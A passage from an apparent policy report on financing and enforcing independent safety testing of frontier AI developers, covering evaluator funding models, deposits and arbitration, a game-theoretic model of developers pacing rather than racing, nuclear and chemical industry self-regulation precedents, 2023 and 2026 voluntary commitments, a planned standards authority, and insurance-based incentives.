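|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays directly | Keep the client | Repeat business and shopping | OpenAI's commission of FrontierMath |
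| The evaluator refuses developers' money | Satisfy its other funders | It still needs the developer's permission to test | METR |
| Philanthropists pay | Do work that donors value | Few donors, who may have strong views | AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits |
| An independent fund collects a levy from the industry | Win the fund's next assignment | Companies may refuse to pay, or gain influence over the fund | A proposed AI Assessment Fund |
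| Evaluators receive assignments by lot | Stay on the approved list | Some subjects have very few specialists | Proposals to rotate evaluators |
| Insurers or customers pay | Protect the payer from losses | Harm to the public may count for little | An AI insurance company is one of AVERI's funders |

Direct payment is the easiest to arrange, and the supply of testing can grow with demand. A contract can make the fee payable in advance and forbid the evaluator to sell the developer anything else. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions for consulting, and Tech Policy Press blames this income for Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud. The same conflict could arise in AI, since a consulting company may have other work from the developers it evaluates. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar,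 Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture, a consulting company, to create an evaluation business.

An evaluator that refuses payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. METR has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. These are also worth money, and a developer can withdraw them. An evaluator that refuses payment also has to depend on another source of income, usually philanthropy.

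Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include foundations, investors, an insurer called the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, described the employees as "people who know where the bodies are buried". They may want tougher scrutiny, but they may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited. Philanthropy also creates political problems. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. A company that dislikes a report could use those ties to dismiss it.

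A levy would bring in more money. Tech Policy Press proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10m to $50m at 2025 levels. Five companies paying $10m each would raise $50m, over four times the size of the AI Safety Fund. If the levy's fund repeated a random fifth of its tests at full cost, it could spend about $42m on first tests and $8m on repeats. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing a single developer.

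Kalkar and colleagues would make the levy compulsory. One body would license evaluators, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The US body that oversees company auditors already collects compulsory fees from the audited companies, and those that don't pay face legal action.

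A voluntary fund cannot force developers to pay, so a developer might stop paying after a harsh report. One remedy is to collect several years' money in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. It put an initial $130m, meant to last six years, into a trust and could not take it back. This kept the board running even when Meta disliked its decisions, though the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. Developers could make similar deposits, but each would still be tempted to let the others pay.

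The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could run such a fund. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the plan to Demis Hassabis's proposal for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers and is funded largely by their fees. If the developers control the new body's board, they could still favour lenient evaluators.

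Assigning evaluators by lot takes the choice away from both the board and the developer. But it requires enough qualified evaluators, and in virology, for example, there may be only one or two. A developer that knows one of two specialists will get the job has good reason to seek favor with both. Kalkar and colleagues instead want an independent committee to pick evaluators for their expertise and rotate the work when several qualify. A developer could object to an evaluator only because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. Without this limit, a developer could, for example, reject two of three candidates and effectively choose its evaluator. Learning a developer's systems takes time, so assignments may need to last more than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex financial audits.

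Customers and insurers can lose money if a model fails, so they have reason to want an accurate report. Brundage told Fortune that big companies buying AI may demand audits. But a bank that uses a model for customer service has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Customers will also pay repeatedly for the same work if each buys its own tests and keeps the results private.

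For developers acting without a government, the most promising combination is probably a fund with money deposited in advance, random assignment of evaluators within each speciality, and some repeat tests. This copies the parts of the Gujarat system that a contract can provide. Evaluators would still be under pressure to protect their future access unless the developers also agreed to admit whichever evaluator the fund assigned.

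### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

Several US proposals would have the government license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against safety standards. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire IVOs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California passed a law in September that lets organisations earn official IVO status but does not require developers to use them.

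The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, objects to how most of these schemes would pay for verification. Its AI Frontiers essay, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that developers would typically select and pay their independent verification organizations (IVOs), giving the IVOs a financial reason to lower their standards. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

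Supporters of IVOs reply that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition pushes them to improve their methods. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, argues for a competitive market of licensed verifiers working to safety standards that the government sets. Fathom accepts part of LawAI's objection. It criticised OpenAI's version of the idea because that version would let developers hire their own auditors without the financial-independence rules that would come with government licensing. Fathom also leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several.

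Reputation provides some discipline. Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron collapsed, and an IVO that approved a disastrous model could lose its customers and its licence. But Andersen's punishment came too late for Enron's shareholders and employees. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few are left. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but false reports were common. The concern is greater for AI, because a verifier that couldn't detect the rarest and worst dangers could still build a good reputation over many years in which nothing went wrong.

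Reputation works better if the people relying on a report decide whose reports they will accept. If large customers ignored reports from lenient IVOs, a developer would gain little by hiring one. But customers would need a way to tell which IVOs were lenient, such as published results from repeat tests.

Having several evaluators helps only if the developer cannot choose which reports to publish. In the earlier example, a developer that hired three evaluators and published the best report had a 49% chance of hiding the flaw. If all three had to publish, the flaw would stay hidden only if all of them missed it, a chance of 0.8% (0.2³). The chance would be higher if they used similar methods and made the same mistakes. Developers can get this benefit without a new law by naming every evaluator before testing begins and giving each one the right to publish.

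## Making the promises hold without a regulator

A developer that has given every evaluator the right to publish may regret it after a bad report. Without a regulator, four things can still make it keep its word: its reputation, the other parties' power to exclude it, money it has deposited in advance, and a claim for damages before an arbitrator or a court. Heavier penalties generally require stronger proof.

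To deter cheating, a penalty has to be large enough to make up for the chance that nobody notices. Suppose a developer can save $10m by secretly skipping a promised test and has a 25% chance of getting caught. Any penalty below $40m leaves it better off cheating.

### Reputation and exclusion

Reputation requires the least proof, because customers can leave over a former employee's story that a court would not believe. A developer with $10bn in annual revenue would lose $40m if 0.4% of its business went elsewhere for a year, so in principle concern for its reputation could be enough to make it keep its promises. But most customers choose a model for its price and abilities, and many could not say which company had broken which promise. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall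 on a whole industry. If five developers shared a $40m loss equally, the one that broke its promise would lose only $8m.

Exclusion punishes only the offender. The other members have to be convinced that it broke its promise, but they can set their own rules of evidence, for instance by treating an evaluator's signed report as sufficient. In the earlier example of five developers sharing a test suite, membership was worth $2m a year to each. At an interest rate of 10%, losing that forever is equivalent to losing $20m today, which would deter a developer from breaking its promise to save $10m if the others were sure to find out. With a 25% chance of discovery, the expected loss is only $5m. The loss is also about $5m if discovery is certain but the developer expects the race to build the most advanced AI to end in three years, after which it would not need the group.

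Members may hesitate to expel a large developer, because they would lose its fees and warnings, and it might sue them under competition law. An expelled developer would also keep any benefit the group cannot withhold. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that companies can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it.

### Deposits

A deposit can make the punishment larger and quicker. Each developer could place $50m with an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds money and releases it under stated conditions. Cheating would then cost $12.5m on average, more than the $10m it saves. An honest developer would get its deposit back with interest when the agreement ended.

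The escrow agent must be able to tell whether a developer has broken the agreement. "Failed to deliver the test logs by 1 March" is easy to check, whereas "tested inadequately" would start a dispute the agent could not settle. The contract also has to name who receives a forfeited deposit. If the money went to rivals or an evaluator, rivals would have a reason to make false accusations and the evaluator would have a reason to find breaches. A research fund that none of them controls would be safer.

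Courts may refuse to enforce a forfeit that looks like a punishment. American courts generally ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss, and English courts ask whether it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The contract should therefore explain how the parties arrived at the sum.

Deposits are better suited to enforcing promises about testing than limits on the speed of development. If a developer could gain $5bn by breaking a limit to reach a new level of capability first, and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to exceed $10bn to deter it, and few companies would leave that much money idle.

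### Damages

Arbitration and lawsuits can produce the largest payments, but they require the most proof. The claimant usually has to show that the developer broke a promise, that this caused a loss, and how large the loss was. Arbitration lets AI companies choose specialists to decide the case and keep their secrets out of a public courtroom. Courts in most countries will enforce the arbitrators' decision.

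Damages work well for an ordinary breach, such as an unpaid fee, but badly for a catastrophe. Suppose developer A promises its rival B to run the $10m test from the earlier example, which cuts the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%, and then skips it. There is a 98% chance that no incident follows, and B then has no loss to claim, even though A exposed it to extra danger. If there is an incident, there is only a 50% chance that the test would have prevented it. Civil courts usually ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the loss, so B's claim could still fail. It would be stronger if the test looked for the specific flaw that caused the incident.

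B's claim would also leave out most of the harm. A contract normally protects only the parties to it, so people who fell ill from a pathogen made with A's model could not sue A for breaking its promise to B, though they might sue for negligence. Commercial contracts also often cap each side's liability, and A cannot pay more than it has.

A better remedy would take effect before anyone is hurt. Courts can order a party to keep its promise when money would not adequately compensate for breaking it, and some arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator who decides within about two weeks. The contract could bar A from releasing the model until the arbitrator has ruled. The evaluator would then have to prove only that A had not run the test, not how much harm might result. Giving the evaluator the right to seek this ruling is also safer under competition law than letting B delay a competing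 product.

### When restraint enforces itself

Developers may not need any of these penalties if each expects a rival to respond to a breach by breaking the agreement too. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when two developers could restrain themselves in this way.

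Each developer chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. Its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable developer is above the threshold, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) generally increases with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

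A developer's own progress raises its profit at rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β (beta). Future profits are discounted at rate r, which must exceed α − β for their total value to be finite.

Suppose the two developers start level with each other and with the threshold. If both advance at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and there is no risk of disaster. For each unit of current profit, all profits from now on are worth

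1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the hazard increases as they pull away from the threshold. The effective hazard, λ (lambda), is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the changing one. Racing is therefore worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing pays at least as well as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second, which means that

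λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that each developer gives up when both slow from speed 1 to speed g.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.9. Slowing down together reduces each developer's growth by 0.5 but avoids a hazard of 0.9, so it is worthwhile. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345, so both developers do 16% better by pacing.

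Developers may still race. A developer in the lead that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps lowering its profit. In this example, that growth is 1, which is more than the 0.9 the developer avoids by slowing down. In one simulation, a developer slightly ahead of a rival that always races got 0.340 by slowing down until the rival caught up and then racing, compared with 0.345 by racing from the start. A developer that is not ahead cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down alone, because its rival determines how far AI has gone beyond the threshold.

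The result is three ranges of hazard. In the table, a pattern is stable if neither developer can gain by departing from it alone.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

An agreement is most useful in the middle range, where both developers prefer pacing but each will race if it expects the other to. A public promise can change that expectation even if no court would enforce it. Each developer can promise to keep pacing as long as the other does, and to race permanently if the other starts racing. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Below the middle range, a promise would need to be backed by an outside penalty.

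Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the threshold and g rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper limit would fall from 1 to 0.8. Racing would then no longer be stable, and a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

### Hidden progress

Developers use new models internally before they release them, but the analysis so far has assumed that each developer sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, and assume that the rival learns about the model only at deployment. A developer can therefore race in secret during the delay and keep the lead it gains, even after its rival starts racing too.

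Pacing fails with any delay when the hazard is low and survives any delay when the hazard is high. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the longest delay that works is about 0.61 units of time, slightly less than profits would take to double if both developers raced. With a delay of 1, cheating is worth 0.410 and pacing 0.400, so both developers would be tempted to cheat.

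Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could solve this problem by tracking progress inside the companies. The evaluator would need permission to tell the rival what it found, or at least that a developer had passed an agreed limit. It would also need to be accurate. If the chance of a false alarm were 5% a year and a single alarm started a race, the agreement would have a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. The developers could reduce that risk by waiting for a second evaluator to confirm the finding.

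Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about restraint than Gan. In Gan's model, developers each choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond to a rival that cheats. Letting developers respond to rivals is more realistic, but the example's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real effective hazard. Two developers may also disagree about it. If one believes it is 0.9 and the other believes 0.4, the second will want to race whatever the first does.

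The model also leaves out harm to the public. Its developers care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so at a hazard of 0.4 both would race, no matter how many other people a disaster would kill. And because the model assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed, it cannot show whether developers would pay for testing that sped it up.

### Inspections in the nuclear industry

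Other industries have tried to enforce safety promises among their own members. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other utilities. It grades the plant and shares the grades with the utilities' chief executives, but not with the public. A manager can therefore speak frankly to the inspectors without causing a news story, but still has to face executives at other utilities who know about a bad grade. Grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance.

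A regulator that can close plants backs INPO's pressure on utilities. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had not fixed the problems. After the shutdown, INPO sharply criticised how the company was managed, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Pressure from other utilities had not been enough by itself, but it became much more effective once the regulator closed the plant.

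Emergency reactor shutdowns in the United States fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but how much is unclear, because the regulator was also demanding more and every operator belonged to INPO, which leaves no comparison group. Unlike AI developers, most utilities were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could help each other run their plants better without losing customers to each other.

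### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry began its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to adopt codes of conduct on pollution prevention and other matters. At first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the programme had no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

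*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic releases from about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of business. The whole industry became cleaner, but members improved no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

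Companies decided for themselves whether to join, so members' pollution might have followed a different trend even if they hadn't joined. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used factors that should affect whether a company joined but not how much its plants polluted. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

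The results for accidents were different. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Their published results show that Responsible Care prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. One possible reason is that an explosion is costly for the company and impossible to hide, whereas neighbours may never notice a slow increase in pollution. If so, a voluntary AI programme would do more to prevent public failures than to reduce dangers that nobody outside the company can see.

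In 2002 the association told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with independent verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Outside certification became compulsory in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' plants still emitted more than other chemical plants, and that their emissions did not start to fall measurably faster after certification began. The certifiers mainly examined how a company managed its environmental work, so a company could pass without becoming cleaner. An AI auditor that checked only whether a developer had a testing procedure could make the same mistake.

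King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and check compliance clearly and impartially. INPO had both discipline and impartial checks from early on. Responsible Care began with no impartial checks and little discipline, although the American Chemistry Council now reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits (*Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, 2024).

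### What became of the 2023 commitments

As with Responsible Care in its first years, nobody had the job of checking whether AI developers kept their early promises to the US government. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing, sharing information about risks and protecting their models' weights from theft. Apple joined them in 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each of the 16 companies using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

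The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A low score does not prove that a company's security was poor, because companies got points only for published evidence and might sensibly keep their defences secret. Some of them also barely develop models of their own. Without an outside check, however, a company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero, just like one that had forgotten its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show compliance and require companies to report on it, for example after six months.

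### The 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific about who should check whom. Each company promises to build technical controls over its models, appoint an internal team to check whether they work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive their reports. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

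President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and agree with it on how thorough the audit will be.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

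- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask the six companies to name their auditors, and a company that has none will be embarrassed. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably name evaluators they already work with. But the accord sets no date for auditors to finish, and each company writes its own minimum standards. A company could meet every deadline with a weak standard and an auditor that had barely started.

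The main pressure on the companies is the possibility of stricter rules. The accord mentions that its measures could later become law, which gives the signatories a reason to show that voluntary controls work. That threat is weaker when the administration opposes regulation, though Congress or the states could still act. The companies could strengthen the accord by writing the same promises into contracts with their auditors that set a date for the report and include a right to publish it.

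### The planned standards authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would take on some of this work permanently. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the body would have no government oversight. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

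The most detailed account of the authority's planned work is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of The Information's reporting for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The authority would set standards, certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or how membership would work. They did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be among the first it assessed, though its standards could later apply to them if their models became capable enough.

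The list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on it. She would understand what evaluators need. But because the authority would certify evaluators, it would need a rule to keep her out of decisions about METR and its competitors.

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation whose power comes largely from the government. Federal law requires most US brokers that deal with the public to belong to it. It can inspect them, fine them and bar people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel one broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

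The planned authority has no such agency above it, and no reported power to fine a developer, make it join or stop it from releasing a model. A developer could leave the authority and release its next model the same day, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public.

Scripps News reported that Demis Hassabis's July proposal included government oversight. The three companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, Stan reported. According to 李, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed it publicly, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

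The founders could still give the authority some power by contract. Each could put down a deposit and lose it for refusing an inspection or hiding an incident. Each could also let the authority publish its findings and agree to accept an arbitrator's decision in disputes. To stop a developer from resigning just before a bad report, the contract could require two years' notice and hold the deposit until the notice period ends. These powers would cover only developers that chose to sign. A power to block releases would bring back the antitrust risk of a joint ban on sales.

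## Using insurers and certificates to reward testing

The planned standards authority depends on rival developers agreeing with one another, but insurers, customers and courts can reward a developer for testing even if its rivals do nothing. An insurer can charge less for a system that passes a test, a business customer can refuse to buy a model without a certificate, and a court can treat certification as evidence that the developer took care.

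### When a lower premium pays for the test

Suppose an insurer covers a large group of AI companies for up to $100m each. Half of them have a 0.9% chance each year of a claim for the full amount and half have a 1.9% chance, but the insurer cannot tell which are which. It expects $1.4m in claims per company each year, adds $0.6m for its costs and profit, and charges every company $2m. This premium is 2% of the $100m limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives 0.3% to 3% of the limit as the typical range for policies that cover mistakes in technology products and services.

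Now an evaluator offers a $300,000 test that only the safer companies pass. The insurer can charge those companies $1.5m, which cuts each one's premium by $500,000. In general, a test pays for itself when the cut in the premium rate, multiplied by the amount of cover, exceeds the test's price. At these rates, a company with only $50m of cover would not take the test, because its premium would fall by only $250,000.

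As safer companies take the test, the insurer learns that the untested ones are mostly riskier and raises their premium towards $2.5m. The gap between the premiums of tested and untested companies grows to $1m. Even the company with $50m of cover now gains from the test, and a riskier company with full cover would spend up to $700,000 a year on improvements that let it pass. Without those improvements, the test would change companies' premiums without making any of them safer.

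The discount reflects only the losses the insurer would pay. If an incident did $1bn of harm, cutting its yearly chance from 1.9% to 0.9% would save society $10m a year but the insurer only $1m. Testing and repairs that cost $3m a year would be well worth the money for society, but no discount would cover them.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make a company careless because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this problem. LawAI points out that lower risks let insurers win customers with cheaper premiums, and that once they have sold a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money. Trout cites a study of US drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

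Insurance seems to have reduced pollution disasters such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased small, frequent pollution. Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good where a rare disaster would hurt people who are not the company's customers, because customers do not already press the company to prevent such disasters.

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that companies ignore losses larger than their assets, and a premium makes them pay for part of that risk in advance. Trout found that this was not the main problem in frontier AI. A company can buy at most about $20bn of cover, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each had assets worth hundreds of billions. A $20bn claim could have bankrupted several of the start-ups. These judgements rest on the companies' finances in 2025, which were changing quickly.

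For the worst disasters, $20bn is too little to make much difference. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125bn of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Trout therefore puts more weight on competition between developers, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfident founders. An insurer isn't competing to build the best model, so it may take the risk of a rare disaster more seriously than the developer it insures.

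An insurer that covers an AI developer still has to estimate the risk. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. In new markets they often sell small policies and wait for claims to come in. For nuclear accidents and hurricanes they model how a disaster would unfold, but this is expensive and makes sense mainly for large policies. An insurer that cannot judge a developer's safety may base the premium on something easy to measure, such as the size of the developer's business. That could discourage the developer from expanding too fast, but it would not reward testing.

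The insurer could instead refuse to cover a developer that has not passed certain tests, much as cyber insurers require customers to use more than a password to log in. Outside evaluators could supply the information it needs. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers' most basic problem is that they cannot see which models their customers use or whether claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way of checking such claims.

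Exclusions are a greater obstacle to rewarding tests for catastrophic risks. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If a policy would not pay for an attack on the power grid, a test showing that a model cannot help with one does not reduce the insurer's expected claims, so the insurer has no reason to offer a discount for the test.

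Competition between insurers can weaken their scrutiny too. An insurer that spends money making a developer safer may lose that developer to a rival that spent nothing on safety and offers a lower premium. Insurers entering a new market may also charge too little to win customers and collect claims data. Trout found evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But if courts only require developers to meet the industry's usual standard of care, a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping that standard low. The insurer would have less reason to do so under strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful.

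Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept damaging findings secret. An AI developer's insurer might similarly prefer that the developer not record bad test results.

Trout proposes requiring a few frontier developers to each buy at least $2bn of insurance against named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude the main threats, and developers could not buy the policy from their own subsidiaries. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because its owners benefit directly from preventing accidents. US nuclear operators have a mutual that insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

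Without such a requirement, Trout expects insurers to offer no meaningful cover for these catastrophes. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that some might sell it if the law required no more than a few hundred million dollars of cover, charging 6% to 10% of the limit each year. A $300m policy would cost $18m to $30m a year. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500m, so a $2bn requirement would need a mutual or a pool that the government made insurers join.

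Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could gain from a larger market. However, Trout does not recommend making insurance compulsory for ordinary product failures, which AIUC and other insurers already cover.

### AI cover in 2026

Most insurance that pays for AI accidents does not mention AI. Brokers told Trout in 2025 that existing policies would probably cover most of the losses seen so far, such as those from a chatbot's false answers. Insurers have begun to change their wording to limit this cover. Verisk, which supplies standard policy language to US insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI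 agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box".

Other insurers sell policies written for AI. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer cover through Google Cloud, although Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such arrangements as exceptions. Armilla, Testudo and AIUC specialise in AI insurance, and AIUC also offers a safety standard for AI agents. A company that both certifies and insures an agent loses money, up to the policy's limit, if its certification is too lenient. But according to Trout, these policies so far cover only small and medium-sized accidents involving the product's own customers.

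Excluding AI from an insurance policy can help the market for testing if the insurer then sells that cover separately to companies that pass a test. If the insurer simply stops covering AI, the developer still has to worry about lawsuits but has no premium that testing could reduce.

### Customers who demand a certificate

A business customer can reward testing directly by refusing to sign a contract without a certificate. A developer that expects to earn $6m from the contract will pay $1m for a certificate, which it can then show to other customers. Businesses already make similar demands. According to Trout, a developer practically has to carry general liability and cyber insurance to sell to large companies.

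Customers mostly ask about failures that would hurt them, such as wrong answers, leaked data or copyright claims. Some AI companies already promise to pay the legal costs of business customers who are sued over copyright. Competition for customers may therefore lead AI companies to fund a lot of testing but neglect their models' most dangerous abilities, which would mostly harm people other than the customers.

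Law could give customers a reason to care about safety certificates. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government confidentially what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, just as employers can face penalties for failing to check that someone may legally work. A developer would not have to pass any test to register, but a similar rule could require buyers to check for a safety certificate.

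### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

If a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, its victims normally bear the unpaid part. Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would pay it. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from the funds through which US insurance companies cover the unpaid claims of insurers that fail.

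In the earlier example, developer A was liable for everyone's losses but could pay only $500m in claims. It skipped a $10m test because the test would have cut its expected losses by only $9m. An incident would cost $2,700m in all, of which A would bear $900m (its own $400m loss and the $500m in claims). Under shared residual liability, its rival B would bear the other $1,800m. Cutting the chance of an incident from 2% to 1% would then reduce B's expected losses by $18m, so B would be willing to give A the missing $1m but would also want to see the test results.

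If four rivals shared the $1,800m equally, the test would save each of them $4.5m. Any one could profitably pay the $1m, though each would prefer that another did. Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, sharing safety tools, or forming a mutual. Many of the largest US law firms insure one another through a mutual even though they compete for clients.

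A developer could take more risks if its rivals pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own funds. That developer then has at least as much to lose as under ordinary liability, and the rivals, instead of the victims, bear the damage it can't pay for.

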